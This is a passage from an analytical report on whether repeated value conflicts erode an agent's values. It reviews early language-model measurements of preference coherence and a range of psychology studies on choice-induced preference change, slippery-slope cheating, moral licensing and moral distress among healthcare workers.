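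An agent may eventually be able to reflect on its values in an orderly way, but it has to settle on a method first, and that early stage may be chaotic. Even orderly reflection wouldn't necessarily protect a minority value such as kindness, because every path of reflection might end with the agent giving kindness no weight.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses the same problem for people. Many philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would value, such as one who knew all the relevant facts. Carlsmith objects that there may be many such versions. Someone who reads a certain novel before having a certain experience may end up with different values than if the order were reversed, even if they would eventually learn everything either way.

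In one example, an altruist discovers that a novel with no false statements or logical errors would turn him into an egoist. He might consider the novel brainwashing before reading it, but afterward he would think he had seen the truth. His later approval can't settle which view is right, because many different procedures would lead a person to approve of how he was changed.

The person's current views about how to reflect may not settle the question either, because those views may conflict with each other. Carlsmith also asks why they should have authority over everything else the person cares about. A wish for consistency, for example, could be one value among many instead of a rule that eliminates the others. If a method of reflection would remove something the person cherishes, they can treat that as a reason to doubt the method.

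Different ways of reflecting may still lead to many of the same conclusions. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that many idealised versions of himself would devote their lives to eating bricks. Where these versions disagree, he concludes that people have to choose which to trust. So whether the assistant's value has eroded or the assistant has changed its mind may depend partly on which method of reflection it or its developers had reason to accept beforehand.

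### Early measurements

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether reflection might destabilise a language model's goals. They start from the idea that a capable agent must know when to abandon a failing plan. Ideally, it would reconsider a goal whenever that would change its next action. But an agent that always did this would also reconsider its highest goals, and might abandon one that had kept it safe only as long as it went unexamined.

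The first experiment used quadratic equations that the models could not solve by factoring, the usual method. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to start by factoring anyway, and asked at intervals whether they should switch to another method. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend switching shortly before it actually switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded, and the researchers had no good way to choose between wordings.

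In a second experiment, models chose repeatedly among three options with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, three versions of GPT-4 had no consistent ranking, and no model reliably settled on the best option.

The third experiment is the most relevant to reflection. Lucassen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with these preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original card. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under all six versions of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

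This gives the second premise some support, since the more capable model consistently chose coherence, but it provides little evidence about which preferences would survive. A model can break a three-card cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and a different card comes last in each case. GPT-4 was not asked which preference it would reverse, or tested to see whether its later choices changed. Cards are also only a means of winning the game, so a model may give up a preference between them more easily than a value. Both models are now several generations old.

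Later work has mostly measured the values models express, without asking the models to revise them. *Incoherent Values?* looks for preference cycles and finds that language models are still some way from full coherence. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* ranks models' values and tests the rankings in new situations. On a small set of comparisons, the rankings predicted most models' trade-offs well, but rephrasing a borderline request to appeal to a model's preferred values generally didn't change whether the model refused. The researchers describe their progress as inconclusive. In *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization*, Tim Hua writes that value drift is not yet a real problem, but that researchers can start working out how to measure it.

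The third and fourth premises would need a different test. Researchers could measure several values in a model, have copies of it resolve the same conflicts in different orders, and then measure the values again. If the same values shrank in every copy, regardless of their original weight, it would probably mean that some drives influence reflection more than others. Researchers could then give the copies new cases in which the shrunken values had much more at stake, to see whether those values regained any weight.

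## Experiments on how choosing changes what people value

Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured how much people value things before and after choosing between them, though the options have usually been posters, jobs or holidays rather than moral values. For a value's losses to add up, choosing against it would have to make a person value it less, and that change would have to last until the next conflict. There is reasonably good evidence that choices change what people value, but how long the change lasts is less clear.

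### Brehm's experiment and a flaw in it

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Usually the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. If the chosen poster goes from 6 to 7 and the rejected one from 6 to 5, their ratings have spread apart by 2 points.

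The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who has turned down a poster feels uncomfortable thinking about its merits, and so comes to like it less. An adviser who had just hurt a client might likewise feel better if she cared less about kindness. If that change lasted, it would be erosion, because easing her discomfort is not a good reason to care less.

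Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Their argument can be followed with two posters:

1. Ratings are imperfect. Someone whose true liking is 6 for poster A and 8 for poster B might happen to rate both at 7.
2. The researcher offers her a choice between A and B because the ratings match.
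3. She will probably choose B, since she likes it more.
4. When she rates the posters again, her errors are as likely to be too high as too low. On average, she gives A a 6 and B an 8.

The gap between the ratings has grown by 2 points, but she likes each poster as much as before. Her choice only revealed a preference that the first ratings didn't show.

Comparing her with people who rate the posters twice without choosing doesn't solve the problem. In these studies, researchers usually excluded anyone who chose the item they had first ranked lower, about a quarter of participants. That left mostly people with a real preference for the higher-ranked item, while the comparison group still included everyone.

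In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) ran the experiment 10,000 times on a computer with simulated participants whose preferences never changed. Ratings of the chosen and rejected options still spread apart after difficult choices, but hardly at all after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so finding it in real people was much weaker evidence for the theory than it had seemed.

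### Better tests

Chen and Risen had some participants rate the items twice before choosing between them. The ratings of the items they later chose and rejected had already spread apart by the second rating, so the choice couldn't have caused the spread. Other researchers can use this order as a control. If the ratings spread further when the choice comes between the two ratings, the extra spread is evidence that choosing changed the ratings.

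Another solution is to prevent people's preferences from guiding the choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot and colleagues had participants rate holiday destinations before and after a blind choice. The choice could not reveal what participants already preferred, but their ratings still changed.

*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected for the flaw, with a total of 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and the analysis found no evidence that unpublished null results explained it. This is a moderate effect. If one group's ratings had shifted by that much and another's had not, a random member of the first group would show more spread than a random member of the second about 61% of the time.

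Choosing something doesn't always make people like it more. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a large online experiment with lotteries that paid real money. Participants first chose between a target lottery and an alternative that was clearly better or clearly worse. Each participant saw one of these alternatives at random, so chance effectively determined whether they chose the target. They then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. People who had first chosen the target picked it about as often as people who had rejected it.

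This is good evidence that choosing has little effect on its own, at least with lotteries. But one option in the first choice was plainly better, so nobody had to give anything up. Alós-Ferrer and Granic point out that they did not test choices that involve a trade-off, as every value conflict does.

### Job offers and coherence shifts

Measuring how much people value the features that options have in common is more informative than measuring how much they like a particular option. Someone can come to like one poster more without changing how much a value counts. Similarly, the adviser could become fonder of a particular blunt verdict without giving candour more weight in the next case.

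Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), used imaginary job offers to study how choosing changes what people value. They asked 80 students how desirable various job features were and how important salary, holidays, commute and office space were. The students then received two offers.

| Feature | Bonnie's Best | Splendor |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $40,800 | $39,400 |
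| Holidays | Generous | Minimal |
| Commute | 40 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Office space | Cubicle | Private office |

The researchers also placed one job in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, assigning the locations at random. When Splendor had the better location, 92% of students chose it, and when Bonnie's Best did, 72% chose Bonnie's Best.

After choosing, students rated the features of their chosen job more favourably than before and those of the rejected job less favourably. The two groups' importance ratings also moved apart for office space, commute and holidays, but not for salary. This is a coherence shift, a change in how much a person values the features of options that supports the option they are choosing. A job's location is no reason to care more about having a private office, so these shifts were not the kind of change of mind that would rule out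 erosion.

Chen and Risen's objection is weaker here. The researchers wrote both offers in advance instead of picking jobs that each student had rated equally, so errors in the first ratings should not have systematically inflated the rating of the job a student later rejected. The randomly assigned location also determined most of the choices.

A second experiment, with another 80 students, tested whether the shift came before the decision. This time the researchers left out the location and told the students to wait before choosing, because one company might be bought and its new jobs eliminated. The students rated the features while they waited and again after choosing. On a scale where lower scores favoured Bonnie's Best, the average for students who chose that job went from −0.07 at the start to −0.22 during the wait and −0.27 after the choice, so about three quarters of their shift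 happened before they chose. The average for students who chose Splendor moved much less, from 0.06 to 0.07 to 0.11, and the change was not statistically significant.

Dissonance theorists held that such changes begin only after people commit to a choice. Simon and colleagues argue instead that the shifts help people reach a decision. Both could be true, since people could also adjust their preferences after deciding.

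### How constraint satisfaction works

Simon and colleagues explain coherence shifts with a constraint satisfaction model, a network with a unit for each option and each feature. Links between the units work in both directions, so a short commute makes Splendor more attractive, and as Splendor becomes more attractive, a short commute seems more desirable. Rival options suppress each other. Activity spreads between the units until the network settles, usually with one option well ahead.

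A simplified version shows what could happen while the adviser considers a single verdict. Suppose that at each step, candour's influence is its usual weight of 0.6 plus a quarter of its current lead over kindness. Kindness's influence is its usual weight of 0.4 minus the same amount.

| Stage of the decision | Candour | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| After one step | 0.650 | 0.350 |
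| After two steps | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| Eventually | 0.700 | 0.300 |

Candour's lead over kindness doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, which makes the decision feel clearer than it did at first. Each increase in the lead causes another, smaller increase. Once she gives the verdict and stops thinking about it, this feedback ends and her weights return to 0.6 for candour and 0.4 for kindness. She would permanently lose some of her concern for kindness only if the process also changed her usual weights.

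### Whether the shifts last

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, tested this by giving 28 students the same kind of job choice and asking them to rate the features again a week later. The researchers told the students that both companies had moved out of state, so that they would consider the choice closed. The desirability ratings had returned to about where they started.

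The students rated importance from 0 to 8. These ratings are closer to what this report calls weight, but they are harder to interpret. For someone who chose Splendor, the winning features are commute and office space, and the losing features are salary and holidays.

| Average importance | Before the offers | At the decision | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning features | 5.70 | 5.90 | 5.16 |
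| Losing features | 5.70 | 4.57 | 4.75 |

The losing features had regained only 0.18 of the 1.13 points they had lost, and the recovery was not statistically significant. But the winning features had also fallen below their starting level, so the gap between the two had shrunk from 1.33 points to 0.41. In a conflict, the gap matters more than either rating alone, because a value can lose importance without losing influence if its rival loses as much. The sample was small, so the remaining gap could be a small lasting effect or chance. The study also had no comparison group that rated the features three times without choosing a job, which might have shown whether importance ratings simply fall with repetition.

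A second experiment, with 82 students, used a delay of 10 to 15 minutes and added another pair of jobs. Desirability ratings returned to about their starting level in three of the four groups. The exception was the group that chose Bonnie's Best, accepting a long commute and a cubicle for more money. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suggest that making sacrifices for money may involve more self-conscious thought. If so, shifts may last longer when people are more aware of what they are giving up, as the adviser might be when she hurts a client.

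Some of the shift can fade even sooner. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, asked 178 people to rate snacks from 1 to 100 before, during and after a series of choices. Some participants rated both snacks in a pair and then picked one. The gap between their ratings widened by 4.0 points during the choice, but in the final ratings it was only 2.1 points wider than at the start. For participants who chose through their ratings alone, the increase fell from 6.5 points to 2.2. About half to two thirds of the shift had disappeared by the end of the session, which took about 45 minutes.

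Lee and Holyoak also found that the ratings spread apart less when the two snacks' first ratings were further apart, by about 1 to 2 points for each additional 10 points between them. If values behave the same way, erosion might slow over time. As kindness grew weaker, the adviser would find her decisions easier, and each one would shift her weights less.

In the longest test with job features, people made the same kind of choice twice, six to eight weeks apart. By the second session, their preferences had returned nearly to their original levels. Their preferences then shifted again to support the second choice, whether or not it matched the first. This is some of the best evidence against compounding in people, because the second shift did not build on the first.

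### Evidence that some changes last for years

Sharot and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012). Participants rated holiday destinations, made hypothetical choices between them, and rated them again immediately afterward and two and a half to three years later. The choices changed the ratings both times, and existing preferences could not explain the change. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make*, the participants were 39 undergraduates who rated 80 destinations by how happy they expected to be there.

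Earlier results were also mixed. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an experiment by Frey and colleagues in which ratings of chosen and rejected books stayed apart for at least 30 minutes after the choice. In an experiment by Walster, people's ratings of jobs shifted in favour of the rejected job after 4 minutes, apparently out of regret, then in favour of the chosen one after 15. By 90 minutes the ratings were no different from the original ones. Chen and Risen's objection complicates such comparisons, because if the ratings spread apart only because the first ones were inaccurate, the spread would not fade over time.

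The results of the job and holiday experiments can both be right because they measured different things. The holiday study measured attitudes to particular places, while the job studies measured attitudes to features that could matter in many other choices. Someone who chose Greece over Thailand might still like Greece more three years later without caring any more about beaches or any less about food. Similarly, if the adviser grew attached to a verdict she had given, it would act like one of her precedents without changing how much weight she gives each value.

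The two kinds of change may also have different causes. A coherence shift in the model fades when the person stops thinking about the decision. But people also work out what they like from what they remember choosing, and this could last as long as the memory. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people picked their favourite jam, researchers secretly swapped it for another, and the participants then gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

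Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo and concludes that she must like it. She may have forgotten that she was in a hurry or that it was on special offer. An adviser could make the same mistake about her values. Looking back on twenty blunt verdicts, she might decide that kindness never mattered much to her, forgetting that each time the client needed to hear the truth. If she then gave kindness less weight, later blunt verdicts would seem to confirm her conclusion, and she could give it less and less weight even if every coherence shift had faded.

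Under the fading rule described earlier, the shifts themselves do little harm if they fade before the next conflict. In most of the job groups they took only 10 to 15 minutes to fade, so an adviser who saw one client a day would have ample time between conflicts. But Simon and colleagues suggest that the effects could last longer when people keep returning to a decision they regret, or when the features are unfamiliar.

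### Trolley cases and general principles

Experiments with jobs and snacks may be a poor guide to moral values, which people often hold more firmly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested moral judgments with versions of the two trolley cases mentioned earlier. A runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person (Switch) or pushes someone into its path (Push). In both cases, saving more lives conflicts with not killing.

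A common justification for treating Switch and Push differently is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the first study in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) had participants judge the cases and then asked them about this principle. Among professional philosophers, 62% of those who saw Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

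The difference was larger when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether bad luck can make someone more blameworthy. Of the philosophers who saw both pairs in the order that encouraged people to judge the cases in each pair differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% of those who saw both in the opposite order. Among philosophers with a PhD and expertise in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. The order of the trolley cases did not have this effect on non-philosophers' principles, perhaps because many of them did not connect the doctrine with the cases.

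The effect on principles did not replicate in a larger study. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect is therefore not a reliable general one, though it might still occur under some conditions, since the second study differed from the first in several ways, including the other cases that participants saw.

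The order of the cases reliably affected participants' verdicts on the cases themselves. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). For some participants, the researchers replaced Push with Drop, in which a lever drops a person into the boxcar's path.

| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
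| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Judging Push or Drop first made people a full point harsher on Switch. Judging Switch first made them only 0.3 points more lenient on Push and 0.5 points more lenient on Drop. People gave more weight to whichever value they had favored in the first conflict, but the increase was larger for not killing than for saving lives. Which value gained more therefore depended partly on which verdict was easier to change.

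The researchers told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them as much as the others. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. This counts against the hope, raised in the discussion of reflective equilibrium, that knowing about order effects would be enough to correct for them.

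These results show path dependence, but they don't show that the losing value became weaker. Someone who has just condemned pushing may condemn flipping the switch just to be consistent, as the adviser does when she follows a precedent. The researchers also tested each person in a single session, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

### Belief revision after one counterexample

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested whether losing a single conflict could weaken a principle for longer. Most people strongly agree that in life-or-death situations, one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. But almost everyone thinks it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others.

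In the first experiment, some participants judged this transplant case and others judged unrelated cases. The transplant group then agreed less with the principle, by 0.79 standard deviations. About six hours later the difference was 0.59, and agreement in the transplant group had not significantly recovered. Only 67 of the 195 participants returned for this second test, though their first answers were similar to those of the people who dropped out.

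Participants might have lowered their ratings only to seem consistent with the verdict they had just given, so a second experiment included people who first rated the principle six hours after judging the cases. If someone who had seen the transplant case were paired at random with someone who had not, the person who had not seen it would agree more with the principle about 67% of the time. Participants' agreement had apparently changed even though nobody asked them about the principle when they judged the cases.

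This looks more like a change of mind than erosion. The principle was that people should *always* do whatever saves the most lives, so a single convincing exception is a good reason to reject it. Someone could reject it and still care as much as before about saving lives.

The experiment doesn't show which of these happened, because participants rated only their agreement with the principle and did not judge a new case in which saving more lives conflicted with something else. If they had become less willing to divert the boxcar in Switch, for example, it would suggest that the conflict had affected more than the wording of a rule. Most participants strongly endorsed the value that lost, so the result also doesn't show that weaker values are at greater risk.

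### One conflict or many

None of these experiments followed one value through a long series of conflicts. Lee and Holyoak's participants made 50 choices, but each snack appeared in only one pair, and the researchers measured how much people liked the snacks, not how much they valued taste or health. In the 2007 study, the two jobs in the second pair differed in other features than the two jobs in the first pair. The experiment with a gap of six to eight weeks repeated the same trade-off, but only once.

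Without a longer series of choices, the same numbers can support very different predictions. In the 2007 study, the losing features were still 0.95 points less important a week after the choice than at the start. If every choice against them caused another loss of that size, six choices would reduce their importance from 5.7 to zero. If only the first choice, or repeatedly rating the same features, caused the loss, their importance might stay near 4.75 however many times they lost.

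## Repeated moral compromise in experiments and in working life

In experiments on cheating, participants can earn more by giving a false answer, and they face this temptation dozens of times. The experiments with jobs, snacks and trolleys never put one value through such a long series of conflicts. If honesty weakens whenever people choose money over it, they should cheat more as a cheating experiment goes on. Evidence also comes from working life, mostly about nurses and doctors who repeatedly have to act against their own view of what a patient needs.

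### Whether small lies lead to larger ones

In *The slippery slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) compared people whose temptations grew gradually with people who met them suddenly. In one of their studies, 92 participants completed 50 rounds of a task in which they briefly saw dots on either side of a line and reported which side had more. One answer paid more, whether or not it was true. For half the participants, the opportunities to cheat built up over the rounds, and for the rest they appeared only in the last five. Everyone faced the same temptations at the end, but the gradual group cheated more.

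*Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) re-analysed these data and found that 26% of the gradual group ended up cheating at every opportunity, compared with 7% of the other group. Those percentages represent only about 12 and 3 people, but a second study by Welsh and colleagues, with 207 participants, showed the same pattern.

Welsh and colleagues attribute the difference to moral disengagement, which means finding excuses for breaking one's own standards without feeling bad. Shortly before the end, participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as that picking the wrong side occasionally is no big deal. The gradual group agreed more, and people who agreed more were more likely to cheat. But everyone who ended up cheating constantly had started before answering these questions, so the excuses may have followed the cheating.

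The gradual group also had longer to discover that nobody punished cheating. This could make people cheat more because it seemed less risky, even if they cared about honesty as much as before. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* mentions an experiment that fits this explanation, in which people who thought about risks and bad outcomes just before a chance to cheat did not cheat.

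Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* describes an experiment by Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues with 80 adults. Participants looked at a jar of pennies and advised a partner, played by an actor, on how much money it held. In some rounds they would earn more if the partner guessed too high. Their lies grew over 60 viewings of the jar. Twenty-five participants did the task in a brain scanner. At first, lying produced strong activity in regions linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala. The response weakened as the lies continued, and a larger drop predicted a larger lie the next time. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who did not take part, said researchers needed to repeat the brain result with a larger sample.

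The lies grew only when the participant gained from them. People also lied when only their partner would benefit, but they did so at a constant rate. This condition is the closest to the adviser's problem because it sets honesty against generosity rather than greed, and repeatedly choosing generosity didn't weaken honesty.

### Sudden bribes

Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found that people were more likely to do something seriously corrupt when the chance came suddenly rather than in steps. In their first study, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for a contract. Some could buy the official in charge a private holiday, which guaranteed an advantage in later rounds. Others could start with a banquet, which gave an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then add the holiday. Both routes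 cost the same in total, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*.

Participants who could give the holiday at once were much more likely to do so. Three more studies gave similar results, including two in which players could win real money. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a single corrupt act is easier to justify than several.

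This counts against the idea that serious wrongdoing needs a run of small steps, but it doesn't show that small steps are harmless. The gradual route required two corrupt acts, and many people may have stopped before the first. Suppose 45% of people would pay for the holiday straight away. On the gradual route, half pay for the banquet, which makes them bolder, and 60% of them go on to pay for the holiday. Only 30% of the whole group then pay for the holiday, even though paying for the banquet made people more likely to do so. Welsh and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same final temptations whatever they had done before.

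### Cheating without deciding to

Reeck and Ariely ran the dot task with 36 students and 100 paid trials. Pressing the button for one side earned ten times as much as pressing the other. Slightly over half the students eventually gave the better-paid answer every time, starting anywhere from the third trial to the 89th. From then on, they answered faster. When the honest answer paid less, their average response time fell from 0.66 seconds to 0.39, as if they no longer looked for the true answer. In a second experiment with 78 students, 19% ended up cheating constantly.

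The share varied greatly with the situation, both in a third experiment and in data that other researchers had collected.

| What varied | More constant cheating | Less constant cheating |
|---|---|---|
| How temptations arrived | Gradually: 26% | Suddenly: 7% |
| What the screen showed between trials | Total earnings: 45% | Number of answers given for each side: 10% |
| A rigged slot machine before each of four rounds | Always lost: 66% by the last round | Always won: 26% by the last round |
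| Who gained from lies about the penny jar | Both people: 72%; only the liar, at the partner's expense: 52% | Only the partner, at the liar's expense: 8% |

Constant cheating rose from 38% in the first round to 66% in the fourth among people who always lost on the slot machine, but only from 19% to 26% among those who always won. Both groups had the same number of chances to cheat, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. The losers may have excused their cheating because they felt unfairly treated.

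Some of the constant cheaters may not have changed during the experiment. Reeck and Ariely classed anyone as a constant cheater who gave the better-paid answer on every trial in the last tenth of the tempting trials, which was about five trials in the first experiment. Someone who cheated on a random 80% of tempting trials throughout would meet that criterion almost a third of the time. People who cheated from the first trial also had no earlier period of honesty.

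The constant cheaters still believed in honesty. They rated their own conduct as less ethical than other participants rated theirs, and they disapproved of constant cheating as much as everyone else did. Showing people how often they had chosen each side cut the rate of constant cheating from 45% to 10%. In the penny-jar experiment, the same people cheated constantly in one block but not in another when the payments changed. Constant cheaters resemble an adviser who no longer asks whether her verdicts hurt but would still give kindness a weight of 0.4 if someone reminded her. However, they expected to feel less ashamed if they stole paper from work, which hints at a wider change.

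*The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles and concluded that few would be likely to replicate and that many studies were missing from the record. Cheating also doesn't always increase with repetition. In one experiment in *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022), it fell slightly, possibly because participants earned money on every trial and got used to the money, whereas the penny-jar experiment paid for only one trial chosen at random. In short experiments, people cheat more when they know they have reached their last chance, apparently because they would regret missing it, and this late rise can be mistaken for a slippery slope.

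### Consistency, licensing and making amends

After a blunt verdict, the adviser might be blunt again because she now thinks of herself as a blunt person. Psychologists call this consistency, and it works against the value she neglected. Or she might feel bad and treat the next client gently, which they call moral cleansing. Moral licensing happens after good behaviour, when someone who has just served a value feels free to neglect it. Every decision between two conflicting values serves one and neglects the other, so both licensing and cleansing favour the value that was neglected last time.

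Jordan, Mullen and Murnighan (2011) asked people to recall something they had done, and those who recalled behaving immorally reported stronger intentions to help others, and cheated less, than those who recalled behaving well. Blanken and colleagues (2015) studied licensing, in which people behave worse after doing something good. Their meta-analysis combined 91 studies with about 7,400 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, about 59% of the time, a random person who had just done something good would behave worse than a random person who had not. Kuper and Bott (2019) re-analysed the evidence with corrections for unpublished results and got much smaller estimates, one close to zero. Licensing may therefore be weak or rare, and these figures provide little evidence about cleansing, in which people behave better after behaving badly.

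Whether people compensate for their past behaviour or stay consistent with it seems to depend on how they think about it. Conway and Peetz (2012) found that people compensated when they recalled the behaviour in concrete detail, but stayed consistent when they thought about it abstractly, as a sign of what kind of person they were. Cornelissen and colleagues (2013) found that people stayed consistent when they thought about moral rules and compensated when they thought about outcomes. An adviser who remembers the poet's face is then more likely to be gentle next time than one who concludes that she has always been a tough critic.

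Making amends could protect kindness indefinitely. Suppose that each time the adviser chooses candour over kindness, guilt moves 0.06 of the weight from candour to kindness, and that a gentle verdict clears the guilt. The weight on kindness is then 0.40, 0.46 and 0.52 in the first three conflicts. With equal stakes, she chooses kindness only in the third, and its weight returns to 0.40. She therefore chooses kindness in one conflict out of three, whereas with fixed weights she never would. If she instead stayed consistent with her past choices, and each choice of candour took 0.06 from kindness, its weight would fall to 0.04 after six conflicts.

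This protection relies on her feeling bad, and the penny-jar experiment suggests that such feelings can fade with practice. Kindness would win one conflict in seven if each defeat moved only 0.02, and none if the guilt disappeared before the next client arrived. As Reeck and Ariely point out, research on licensing and consistency usually covers only two acts in a row, so it can't show whether people still make amends after the twentieth compromise.

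### Moral distress and what it leaves behind

Professionals may face such conflicts for decades. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term moral distress in 1984 for what nurses feel when they know the right thing to do but their institution makes it nearly impossible. Researchers have since widened the term to include other professions and cases where people are unsure what is right. Typical causes are having too many patients to care for safely, or continuing aggressive treatment at a family's insistence when it no longer seems to help the patient. Good care is usually the value that is overridden, often by someone else's decision.

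Moral residue is the distress that remains after such an event. In 2009, Epstein and Hamric proposed that it builds up with each event and called this the crescendo effect. Suppose each event adds 10 points of distress, 2 of which never fade. Distress then peaks at 10 the first time, 12 the second and 30 the eleventh, even though the events are equally bad.

The model is at first the reverse of erosion. Someone who reacts more strongly to each new compromise hasn't stopped caring, and the neglected value may even have become harder to ignore. But the strain can't grow forever. Nikolic (2026), in *Adverse Moral Selection*, summarises the three ways in which Epstein and Hamric expected it to end:

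- The person becomes numb and stays in the job while caring less.
- The person objects on grounds of conscience, more and more often.
- The person burns out and leaves.

Only numbing erodes a person's commitment to the value. Objecting could help settle the conflict in the value's favor, and someone who leaves may care about the value as much as ever.

People may also recover after compromising their values. Coremans, Saerens and colleagues (2024), in *From moral distress to resilient ethical climate among general practitioners*, interviewed 13 doctors in Belgium. One had learned to keep quiet when patients disliked his or her ideas, and another sometimes began palliative sedation without fully supporting it. But others recovered by taking time off and talking to colleagues, and then learned from the experience. The sample was small, and the interviewers worked in the same groups of practices,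 so the interviews show that recovery happens but not how often.

### What the surveys support

For *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job* (2023), Maunder, Heeney and colleagues surveyed staff at a Toronto hospital six times over 15 months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They measured moral distress in 213 people and based their main analysis on the 151 who worked with patients. At the last survey, 5% of those who had earlier reported minimal moral distress were considering leaving their job or healthcare, compared with 35% of those with medium distress and 38% with high distress.

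The surveys also measured depersonalisation, a loss of empathy and concern for patients that resembles numbing. The average score rose at every survey, from 4.8 to 7.5 out of 30, while emotional exhaustion rose and fell with the waves of the pandemic. People with more moral distress at the third survey had more depersonalisation at the sixth. People with more depersonalisation at the first survey also had more moral distress at the third, so Maunder and colleagues suggest that each may increase the other.

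That would be a form of compounding, but the evidence for it is thin. When Maunder and colleagues used moral distress to predict later depersonalisation, they adjusted for age and type of job but not for how depersonalised people already were. The result could therefore come from staff who were detached from the start and stayed that way. The analysis also used moral distress from only one of the six surveys, so it can't show residue building up. And if depersonalisation meant no longer caring, depersonalised staff should have felt less moral distress, not more. Maunder and colleagues suggest that depersonalisation may be a defence by people who still care, which would make it a poor measure of a value's weight.

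Most studies in this area are cross-sectional, meaning they survey each person once. Walls, Claffey and Galvin (2026), in *Moral distress in healthcare professionals working with motor neuron disease*, surveyed 230 professionals in 17 European countries. Two thirds recognised moral distress in their own work, and 26% had considered leaving or changing their position because of the difficulties of caring for these patients. Those who recognised moral distress were more likely to have considered leaving or changing their position.

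A single survey can't establish whether moral distress or the wish to leave came first. Moral distress may make people want to leave, people who already want to leave may notice more to be distressed about, or an understaffed clinic may cause both. The survey also records thoughts of leaving, which many people never act on, and misses everyone who has already left. Comparing new staff with veterans is no substitute for following the same people over time. Maunder and colleagues cite a review in which longer experience went with stronger moral distress. Moral residue may build up over the years, but experienced staff may also have trained under different standards or moved into jobs with harder decisions.

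### How a workforce can lose a value when nobody changes

If the most distressed people leave, a profession can lose a value even though no individual has lost it. Nikolic calls this adverse moral selection. Suppose a hypothetical firm pushes all 100 of its advisers to be blunt. Forty give kindness a weight of 0.6 and sixty give it 0.2, so the average is 0.36. Each year 20% of the kinder advisers and 5% of the others quit, and the firm fills every vacancy.

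If 40% of recruits are always kinder people, the firm has 26 kinder advisers after five years and eventually settles at about 14. The average weight on kindness falls from 0.36 to 0.26, although nobody changes their mind. If the firm instead hires people in proportion to its current staff, about 12 kinder advisers remain after ten years and 3 after twenty, and the number keeps falling towards zero. The share of kinder advisers lost each year also rises from 9% to almost 15%, because fewer replacements arrive.

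Nikolic's argument includes a similar feedback loop, in which the people who stay gain seniority and set the standards for everyone else, including what counts as a failure. He also argues that distress falls on those who feel answerable for an outcome, who may not be the ones who caused it. In his example, a resuscitation fails because someone forgot to order a supply. The doctor in charge is troubled for days, while the person who forgot feels nothing. The doctor, who feels more responsible, is therefore more likely to leave, or to stay and become numb. Resilience training could make matters worse if it keeps people like the doctor in their jobs without changing the conditions that wore them down.

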